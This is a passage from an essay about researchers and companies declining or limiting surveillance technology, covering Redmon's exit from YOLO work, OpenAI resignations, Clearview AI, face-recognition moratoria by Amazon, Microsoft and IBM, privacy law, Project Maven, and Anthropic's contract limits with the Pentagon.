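*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the YOLO family as widely deployed. Sapkota and Karkee list surveillance among its uses, alongside robotics, agriculture and manufacturing. Neither paper names a police force or camera network that uses YOLO. The claim that the US Army used Redmon's algorithms rests on his own account, though he had little reason to invent something that embarrassed him.

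The best recent evidence about open models in general comes from Ukraine. Most of the algorithms that steer its AI-guided drones on their final approach derive from free, open-source models, according to Breaking Defense (2025). YOLO is an obvious candidate because it is free and fast, but that doesn't prove these drones use it.

CSIS's report also indicates that armies find labelled footage hard to get, while general detection methods are already available. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wanted software that could recognise Russian equipment in drone footage, but no commercial product could do this in 2022. The team first collected and labelled a large set of military images, with help from volunteers and companies, and then found that several small, specialised models worked better than one large model. A vision researcher who stops improving detectors is therefore withholding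 something that armies can easily get elsewhere.

### What other researchers think about refusing

Redmon's effect on his colleagues is harder to trace than his effect on the technology. His decision didn't prompt the NeurIPS impact statement, which came first. Some researchers thought he had made a mistake, and some told him to move to medical imaging. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness. *Code No Evil* similarly argued that shaping the field from within might be more powerful than opting out.

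Redmon became a voice for people with similar concerns. In April 2026 he was an invited speaker at the AI for Peace workshop, held at a major machine learning conference in Rio de Janeiro. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), a paper presented there, discusses the part that AI researchers play in developing weapons. Garcia, Impett and colleagues then organised a workshop for NeurIPS 2026, *AI for Peace*, about how armies adapt machine learning, possibly without the knowledge of the researchers who developed it. It is unclear how many people, if any, have stopped vision research because Redmon did.

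Many researchers share at least some of his worries. *Nature*'s 2020 survey covered 480 people who worked in facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Two-thirds were from Europe and North America, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in China. The figures below come from Biometric Update's summary.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric research on vulnerable groups | Is or may be unethical | 71% |
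| | Acceptable if people consent | About 25% |
| Use of people's pictures in facial recognition research | Needs their specific informed consent | 40% (193 of 480) |
| Research that infers traits such as sexuality or ethnicity | Should not happen at all | About 15% |
| | Needs informed consent | Over 40% |
| Approval by an ethics board | Should be required | Just under 50% |
| | Depends on the research | About 25% |

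Most respondents evidently thought that research on vulnerable people could be unethical even with signed consent forms, a stricter view than publishers took of the Dalian photographs. But few wanted to rule out a whole topic of research. When *Nature* asked how to prevent unethical studies, a slight majority chose peer review of how a study treats its human subjects, and more than 40% supported stricter checks and retractions by journals. Fewer supported refusing to fund or work with the organisations involved, so respondents tended to prefer measures that others would carry out.

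A second survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked more directly about work that researchers should refuse. Its 524 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. A strong majority also wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. A general-purpose detector falls between a weapon and a logistics program, so many people who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon could improve YOLO without thinking it wrong.

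### What refusing can cost a junior researcher

Redmon had won awards and public attention before he stopped. Most young researchers have neither. Raman and colleagues, the graduate students troubled by the patent study, describe refusing from that position. They worked in different areas of AI and understood that following the dominant research agendas would make an academic career in computer science easier to reach. Some established researchers warned them that they might become "merely" the "ethics person" in their field, with colleagues discounting their technical skills. The students also worried about seeming naive if they asked whether a technology needed to exist at all.

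Three people feared or heard about these consequences, but no one has counted actual job losses. Their account helps explain why people who privately disapprove might rarely refuse. Research, teaching and administration left little time for such questions, and their fellow students were curious but kept an emotional distance. The three eventually found support among education scholars at Stanford, and they recommend acting collectively because it reduces each person's risk and isolation.

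### Does it matter if someone else will do the work?

Critics of refusals like Redmon's often argue that they achieve nothing, because a refusal has an effect only if things would have gone differently without it. If an equally capable person takes over at once, the technology is developed just as soon, and the refuser has lost a career and some influence. The Decoder took this position when it wrote that Redmon's retirement would certainly not hold back AI research, and the history of YOLO largely supports it.

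Replacing a researcher who stops may still take time. Two years passed between YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, compared with 16 months between the second and third versions, so Redmon's absence may have slowed the series by some months. The delay to the whole field was probably smaller, because a rival detector, RetinaNet, was already more accurate than YOLOv3 on COCO's main measure, though almost four times slower. Delay matters more when few people can do the work, or when a government uses the extra time to write a law.

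Refusing can also send a signal. Redmon had expressed the same worries in 2018, but in a paper that also introduced a better detector. His later statement was more credible because he had given up work he loved and was very good at. But a signal only helps if people act on it, and at least six groups went on to release new versions of YOLO.

A third reply does not depend on consequences. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs a job and is offered one in a weapons laboratory. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Williams thought it a mistake to treat George's deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation, because a person has a special responsibility for what he himself does. This seems a sufficient reason for Redmon to stop, but not a reason to expect that his stopping will reduce surveillance.

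Redmon mainly argued that facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers thought seriously about its risks. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Suppose that six groups can each build the next detector and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all six refuse is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that somebody builds it. Real decisions aren't independent, so organising can help. People who know that others will refuse have less reason to think their own refusal is pointless. Organising is easier inside one company, where staff share an employer and can identify each other, as Google employees did when they protested against the drone-imagery contract Project Maven in 2018.

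### Two departures from OpenAI

Resignations from companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, partly test these replies. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its effort to security, monitoring and safety.

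OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other groups. It also created a safety committee on its board, although it is hard to know how much Leike's criticism contributed. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same kind of research. Redmon had been building the technology he worried about, but Leike had been trying to make AI safer, so his departure risked removing a source of restraint from OpenAI. The advice to shape a field from within is stronger here, but Leike had tried that and concluded that it was not working.

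Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as its systems became more capable. He had urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", according to The New York Times, but OpenAI did not slow down. Kokotajlo also refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

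OpenAI could hire another governance researcher, but it could not buy Kokotajlo's silence from anyone else, and this was the point on which he got results. Press coverage and internal documents also put pressure on the company, so he was not solely responsible for the change. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements altogether, let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, and not punish those who went public when other channels had failed.

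## Face recognition products that companies withheld

Redmon could stop improving YOLO but could not take back the versions he had published, so he had less control over it than a company has over software it keeps secret. In the 2010s Google and Facebook each had software that could identify a stranger from a photograph, and neither released it. The start-up Clearview AI then built a similar tool and sold it to police. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited sales of their own face recognition products in June 2020, a few months after the public learned about Clearview.

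### What Google and Facebook had built

Google already used face recognition in its photo service Picasa. According to Fierce Network's *Google privacy storm may stall face recognition plans*, the company left the feature out of Goggles, an app that analysed phone pictures, after privacy campaigners warned that the technology could become an ideal tool for stalkers. But in April 2011, Mangalindan reported in *Today in Tech* that Google was developing a mobile app that would bring up the contact details of people in a photo.

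Newser's *Google* (2011) reports that in May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would cross it. On 31 May he said of face recognition at a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as adding that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

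Later that year, Schmidt said at the University of Minnesota that Google's system could photograph a room and identify the people in it. He put the chance of success at 50% if the picture was taken from the front and the internet held at least 13 photos of the person. The Star Tribune's report of the talk also quotes him as saying that everyone had that many. A tool that failed half the time under good conditions would have been a fairly weak product, so Google gave up less than Schmidt's remarks might suggest.

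Facebook later developed a face recognition tool that it never released. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, has described a demonstration at Facebook's headquarters in early 2017, in which an engineer wore a smartphone on the brim of his cap and the phone named the people he looked at. In 2021 Facebook's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that identifying someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that wide access was "a debate we need to have with the public", according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

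Both companies gave privacy as their reason. They may also have worried about the law, since a 2008 Illinois statute restricted the collection of face scans. In a talk that the University of Virginia's law school hosted and published, Hill said that Facebook had discussed offering face recognition in glasses but was "a little bit afraid that it might be illegal".

### How Clearview built a similar tool

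Clearview's main founder, Hoan Ton-That, was not a computer vision researcher. He had made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. His company needed a large collection of named faces and a way to search it.

Clearview wrote software that copied photographs and their web addresses from public web pages, without the consent of the people pictured. Hill told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that the sources included Facebook, Instagram, Venmo and LinkedIn.

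For the second, Clearview used a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To identify a stranger, the software converts the new photo into a list, finds the closest stored lists and shows the web pages those photos came from, one of which often gives the person's name.

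The New York Times reported in 2020 that Clearview's engineers derived their algorithm from academic papers. "I was standing on the shoulders of giants," Clearview's co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, told the reporter Kashmir Hill. Google's decision to keep its own system secret did little to stop him, because other researchers were publishing what he needed.

Clearview's first uses were political. According to Hill, the founders had the idea at the 2016 Republican convention and tried the software at a party for Donald Trump's inauguration, where it helped them turn away at least two anti-fascist activists. They later prepared to pitch it to Hungary for border control, with people linked to George Soros's Open Society Foundations already loaded into the system. The company then found its main market in police departments. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, told Hill he had run a stack of unsolved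 fraud cases through a free trial and got "hit after hit".

Clearview kept all this quiet. Hill learned of it in autumn 2019 from documents released through a public records request. When she asked police officers to run her photo, several stopped talking to her. She later found that Clearview had set an alert on her face and was calling officers who searched for it. Her article appeared on 18 January 2020. By then Clearview had about 3 billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it, by the company's own count as reported by Hornyak.

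Clearview also had customers outside the police. Schneier (2020) noted in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* that Clearview had licensed its app to a handful of companies for security and that Twitter had told it to stop scraping photos. According to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*, a data breach soon afterwards revealed many more commercial customers.

### How much time the restraint bought

The lead time is the interval between one company's decision to withhold a capability and its general availability from someone else. Here it depends on what counts as general availability. DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020) reports that Clearview had been selling to police since 2017. The New York Times described the Indiana State Police as Clearview's first customer, after a trial that began in February 2019. The Times account seems more reliable because the claim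 came from the company. Clearview has never been open to the public, but a similar search engine called PimEyes is, and Hill found it unimpressive in 2020 and alarmingly accurate in May 2022.

| Event | Time since Google's announcement (May 2011) | Time since Facebook's demonstration (early 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana police try Clearview, February 2019 | 7 years 9 months | About 2 years |
| Public learns of Clearview, January 2020 | 8 years 8 months | About 3 years |
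| Accurate search open to anyone, May 2022 | 11 years | About 5 years |

The Google figures overstate the effect of the company's restraint. Clearview could often identify people whose faces were partly covered, which Google's 2011 system probably could not do, and much of the delay was the time neural networks took to improve. Facebook's two to three years are a better guide to how long a company can hold back something that is already practical.

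Google's and Facebook's decisions to withhold face search still mattered, because either company could have given it to hundreds of millions of people at once. PimEyes charged users about $30 a month to see where each photo came from. The delay also gave lawmakers time to act, but Congress did not use it.

### The promises of June 2020

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, on photographs of members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to criminal mugshots. Over the next two years, civil rights groups and some investors urged Amazon to stop selling the service to police (Fortune, 2020), but Amazon disputed the test and continued the sales. It changed its policy only after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the United States.

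IBM acted first, writing in a letter to Congress on 8 June that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). It opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The withdrawal covered all customers, not just police, and had no end date. However, IBM would continue to support existing clients, according to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

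Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Groups such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children could keep using the service to find trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon hoped that a year would give Congress time to write rules.

The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling face recognition to police and would keep withholding it from them until there was a national law (Michigan Public, 2020).

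### Amazon's narrower wording

Amazon narrowed its moratorium within weeks. The June statement had referred to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" in general. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June. From 26 June, the terms applied the moratorium only to criminal investigations.

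Congress passed no face recognition law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). This is one of the few cases with a known date in which a company kept a promise it could have let lapse.

The moratorium was still in the terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated on 11 May 2026. It covers the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", except to find missing persons. But the same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, such as training their staff and publishing a description of what they do. These conditions would be pointless if the moratorium covered every such agency, so Amazon evidently doesn't count all of them as "police departments".

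Federal agencies are the most likely candidates. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and videos for nudity, weapons and explosives. When Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered the FBI, Amazon did not answer directly. It said any suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium was false, and pointed out that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces. The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the agency uses Rekognition to compare faces.

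Amazon's moratorium on police use also does not cover armies. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for face recognition. The documents do not show that Rekognition led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. AWS replied that it could not see its customers' workloads. If so, Amazon must also find it hard to tell whether police are breaking the moratorium. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Amazon says it has kept its word worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

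### Microsoft and IBM since 2020

Microsoft has kept its promise and added to it. The version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* online in June 2026 prohibits use of the company's face recognition by or for a US police department until there is "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". Anyone who sets up the service must agree to this. Since 2022 customers have also had to apply for access and state their purpose, and in May 2024 Microsoft extended the police ban to the OpenAI models it offers, as described in Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

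Microsoft's ban is strict, but it covers only "state or local police" in the United States, not federal agencies. In other countries, Microsoft prohibits police from using body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in real time, but it permits face matching to help prosecute a suspect who has already been caught, subject to conditions such as an independent judiciary.

Microsoft's condition for ending the ban remains unmet. In September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and would withhold some grants from states without similar bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The bill would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use such a system (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

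IBM's position is harder to establish because it sells no product with terms that outsiders can check. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a system that would let police and immigration officers match faces and fingerprints against stored records. IBM replied that the system could not process video and was not for mass surveillance. A custom system for one government is not "general purpose" software, so the contract did not violate the wording of IBM's promise, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would have expected it to rule out such a contract.

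### Axon and Meta

Axon, the leading supplier of police body cameras in the United States, acted a year before the others. In June 2019 its ethics board advised against face recognition on the cameras because it was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Up to 50 officers took part. The cameras did not alert them to matches, which other staff reviewed later. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired Axon's ethics board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

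In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed a system that people were using to recognise their friends in photos, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It left open the possibility of using face recognition again, noting that the technology was useful for verifying identity and preventing fraud. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts.

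The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people, using a feature called "Name Tag" internally. Meta was considering limits, such as recognising only people who were connected to the wearer or had public accounts. Even with such limits, the feature would be close to the tool that Facebook had withheld since 2017.

| Company | Original limit | Latest dated position | Result |
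|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | No face search for strangers | Still withheld in October 2023 | Stood until at least then |
| Axon, 2019 | No sale of face matching on body cameras, for now | Police trial in December 2025 | Ended for trials, no sale announced |
| IBM, June 2020 | No general-purpose face recognition | UK government contract reported in 2023 | Stood as worded |
| Amazon, June 2020 | No police use for one year, except rescue work | Terms of May 2026 cover only police departments' criminal investigations | Narrowed, but extended in time |
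| Microsoft, June 2020 | No sales to US police before a national law | Same condition in June 2026 | Stands |
| Meta, November 2021 | Face tagging closed | Other uses since 2024, glasses feature planned | Partly reversed |

### Competitors, customers and politics

Competitors made the large companies' restraint less effective, but there is little sign that they ended it. By late 2023, Clearview had been publicly known for almost four years, and neither Google nor Meta had released a similar product. Amazon and Microsoft also kept their limits on police sales while Clearview grew. Allyn (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, reported that most observers still expected competition to push the large companies into releasing such products eventually, since they had also kept their chatbots in the laboratory until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

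Customer demand explains more about where companies limited face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft had little police business to lose, because most departments bought face recognition from lesser-known firms, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, paid about $7 a month for its searches. The limits are weakest where there are larger customers, such as the Home Office for IBM, or the FBI and foreign armies for Amazon. By contrast, Axon, which depends on police forces for most of its revenue, moved toward putting face recognition on officers' cameras.

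Axon could argue that it reopened the question because the technology had improved, and not only because of pressure from customers. Its board had objected to poor accuracy in 2019, and face recognition did become more accurate. Six companies are too few to separate the effect of better technology from that of customer pressure with much confidence.

The political climate best explains why the promises began. Three companies acted within four days of each other during the largest protests in decades, although the ACLU had published its test two years earlier. The political climate does not explain why Amazon and Microsoft still had their limits in 2026, when the protests were long over and the federal government was buying more surveillance technology. They likely kept the limits because doing so did little harm to their business and removing them would have attracted attention. Meta seems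 to have considered this kind of attention, since The New York Times reported that an internal memo from 2025 suggested launching the glasses feature when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns.

On this evidence, the industry never developed a norm against selling face recognition to police, since most suppliers kept selling it. A few large companies kept their own promises, mostly where they gave up little by doing so.

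### The Illinois biometric privacy act

Clearview did what larger companies would not, so only the law could restrain it. The most effective law has been the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and it lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a company with millions of users could face very large damages.

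In February 2021, a judge approved Facebook's $650 million settlement of a case about its photo tagging. The company closed the tagging system about eight months later. It attributed the closure to public concern and unclear rules, but the settlement must have made the feature much less attractive.

Clearview's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, argued that the company was exercising its constitutional right to free speech by analysing public information, much as Google does when someone searches for a name. According to Hill's talk, the judge disagreed, ruling that Clearview could scrape photos and have people look through them but could not derive face prints without consent. The ruling therefore restricted the step that makes searching billions of faces practical.

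In May 2022 Clearview settled with the ACLU. It agreed never to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell to any agency in Illinois, including police, for five years. The settlement made the limit that Clearview had claimed to observe in 2020 binding. In a separate class action, a judge in March 2025 approved a settlement that gives the people in the database a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company did not have enough cash to pay them. Awkwardly, these people will receive more if Clearview does well.

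The act has also influenced companies that nobody has sued over police sales. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) lists it among the laws that Rekognition customers may have to follow. But Illinois lawmakers reduced the legal pressure in August 2024 by limiting damages to one violation per person rather than one per scan.

### The European ban on scraping faces

The European Union's AI Act went further, prohibiting AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

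No fine under this ban appears to have been announced. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had already fined Clearview €20 million each in 2022 under older data protection law, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with the first decision. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintained that European law did not apply to it, so a heavier fine under the AI Act would be just as hard to collect.

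The ban covers creating or expanding a database, so it applies less clearly to a company that only searches a database it already has. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude face images used only to train or test a model, provided that nobody is identified, so data protection law, rather than the ban, governs most scraped research datasets. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not weakening the scraping ban.

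Companies that do business in Europe have a stronger reason to comply. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* uses almost exactly the act's wording to prohibit customers from building face databases. This prohibition repeats a legal duty, whereas Microsoft's earlier restriction on police use was voluntary.

### Solved cases and wrongful arrests

The main argument for police use of face recognition is that it identifies people whom other methods miss. In Indiana, detectives had a bystander's video of a man shooting someone in a park. He had no driving licence or adult arrest record, so he was not in government databases, but Clearview found him in a social media video within 20 minutes. In a child abuse case that Hill describes, a federal investigator found the suspect in the background of a stranger's Instagram photo. Harvard's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*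 (2023) describes an audience discussion about identifying people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, whose bodies could then be sent home. Clearview's critics should take such cases seriously, but the people who report these successes also select them, and police rarely publish how many searches produced no useful lead.

Accuracy has also improved. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, using a database of about 26 million photos. Those photos were mostly clear portraits, and results are much worse with a grainy still from a shop camera.

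A larger database also produces more false matches. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 3 billion faces would produce about 3,000 false matches, and a search of the 40 billion that Clearview later advertised would produce about 40,000. The software shows only the closest matches, but these are the people who look most like the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, every result is an innocent person.

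Police stopped Randal Quran Reid on a highway in Georgia the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 and arrested him on charges of stealing designer handbags in Louisiana, where he had never been. Clearview had wrongly matched him to a man on a shop's camera, and detectives treated his many Facebook friends in New Orleans as supporting evidence. He spent about a week in jail and paid thousands of dollars to lawyers. Detroit police held Robert Williams for nearly 30 hours in 2020 because of a similar error.

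The Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. The ACLU filed two more lawsuits in 2026, over cases in Maryland and Florida. The true number is probably higher, since defence lawyers have told Hill that some people prefer not to come forward. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black.

Police usually blame poor detective work rather than the software, and Hill agrees that the police work was bad in every case she covered, but the software contributes to it. Detectives tend to trust a computer's answer, and an eyewitness who is then shown the photo is likely to agree, because the software picked someone who resembles the suspect. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit barred its police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. Amazon's terms similarly require a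 trained person to examine the evidence independently before acting on a match.

Better software and stricter procedures would prevent many of these arrests, but some critics would still object. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. An activist told Hill that focusing a campaign on errors was "leading with your chin", because companies could fix the errors and then put cameras everywhere. In Moscow, where cameras across the city run face recognition, police have correctly identified people who protested against the war in Ukraine and come to their doors the next day.

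## Limits on surveillance use: Google's pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Amazon and Microsoft gave up few sales when they limited police use of face recognition. The US military is a far larger customer, and two companies have tried to limit what it does with their AI. In 2018, Google published a list of uses it would not support, then deleted it in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote limits into its contracts and kept them when the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that it drop them.

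### Project Maven and the employees' letter

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with software that detected objects such as vehicles and pointed them out to human analysts. YOLO performs the same task, though Maven used military labels. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images to train the software. Google's contract was worth about $9 million, very little for a company of its size.

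The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the signers included dozens of senior engineers and that the software could help aim drone strikes. In the letter, *We work for Google* (2018), the employees called Maven "a customized AI surveillance engine". They wanted Google to cancel it and adopt a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", as quoted by The Washington Times (2018).

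Google described its work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In May, Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen employees had resigned. In early June, Google confirmed it would not renew the contract.

The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the contract, and Maven grew to combine satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit for Maven's main software to $1.3 billion through 2029.

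### What the surveillance clause ruled out

Pichai published Google's *AI Principles* on 7 June 2018, days after the decision on Maven, according to the Associated Press' *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018). The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. One was technology that would "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The others were weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google added that the list might change.

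Google did not say which norms it meant or who would judge whether a customer had violated them. International human rights law protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, but governments disagree about what is arbitrary, and many intercept communications in bulk. The clause could be read strictly, as ruling out mass surveillance, or loosely, as allowing whatever most governments already did. Fortune (2018) called the pledge vague on the day it appeared.

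The human rights group ARTICLE 19 pointed out another gap: companies often collect data for reasons unrelated to surveillance, and police can then order them to hand it over. Google's records of phone users' locations were an obvious example, and a promise about what Google would build did not protect those records.

The clause might not have ruled out Maven. Armed forces have long filmed other countries from the air, and the weapons exclusion covered only technology mainly meant to injure people or to directly help injure them. Google had called its work on Maven non-offensive, so it could have renewed the contract and claimed to be following its principles. The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology and got something much narrower.

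Still, the principles seem to have influenced at least one expensive decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

Google later returned to this market with the pledge still in place. In 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google said the contract was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Employee protests against Maven, a far smaller contract, had succeeded in 2018, but when employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google kept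 the contract and dismissed about 50 of them, by the organisers' count.

### How Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google added a note above Pichai's 2018 post saying that it had updated its principles. The new version replaced the list of excluded applications with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep Google's work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", among other goals. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

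Pillai (2025), in *Talk Is Easy*, inferred that Google no longer considered weapons and surveillance off limits, and called the reason "obviously commercial". Google's competitors had moved into defence by then. Anthropic, for example, had been offering Claude to US defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon since November 2024. But Google could have wanted the revenue and also believed that democracies needed its help.

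Google's norm against weapons work clearly eroded, because the old text ruled out some weapons and the new text rules out none. The change on surveillance is harder to measure. Google still mentions human rights, but as a goal for its oversight, whereas the old list named things it would not do. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI agents, and in December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. It isn't clear that the 2018 clause would have prevented either deal, but after Google deleted the list, employees and outsiders had no published exclusion to hold the company to.

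### The two limits in Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic accepted military work from the start of its dealings with the Pentagon but tried to exclude particular uses. The fullest public account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

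Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The surveillance clause did not protect foreigners, and the limits left the military broad freedom to use Claude. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven's software used Claude to suggest and rank targets, according to The Washington Post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, but that such a use would not have violated the company's limits.

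In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but insisted on keeping the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But US agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. A clause allowing all lawful uses would rule out illegal surveillance but permit this kind until Congress or a court prohibited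 it, whereas Anthropic's clause presumably would not permit it at all.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

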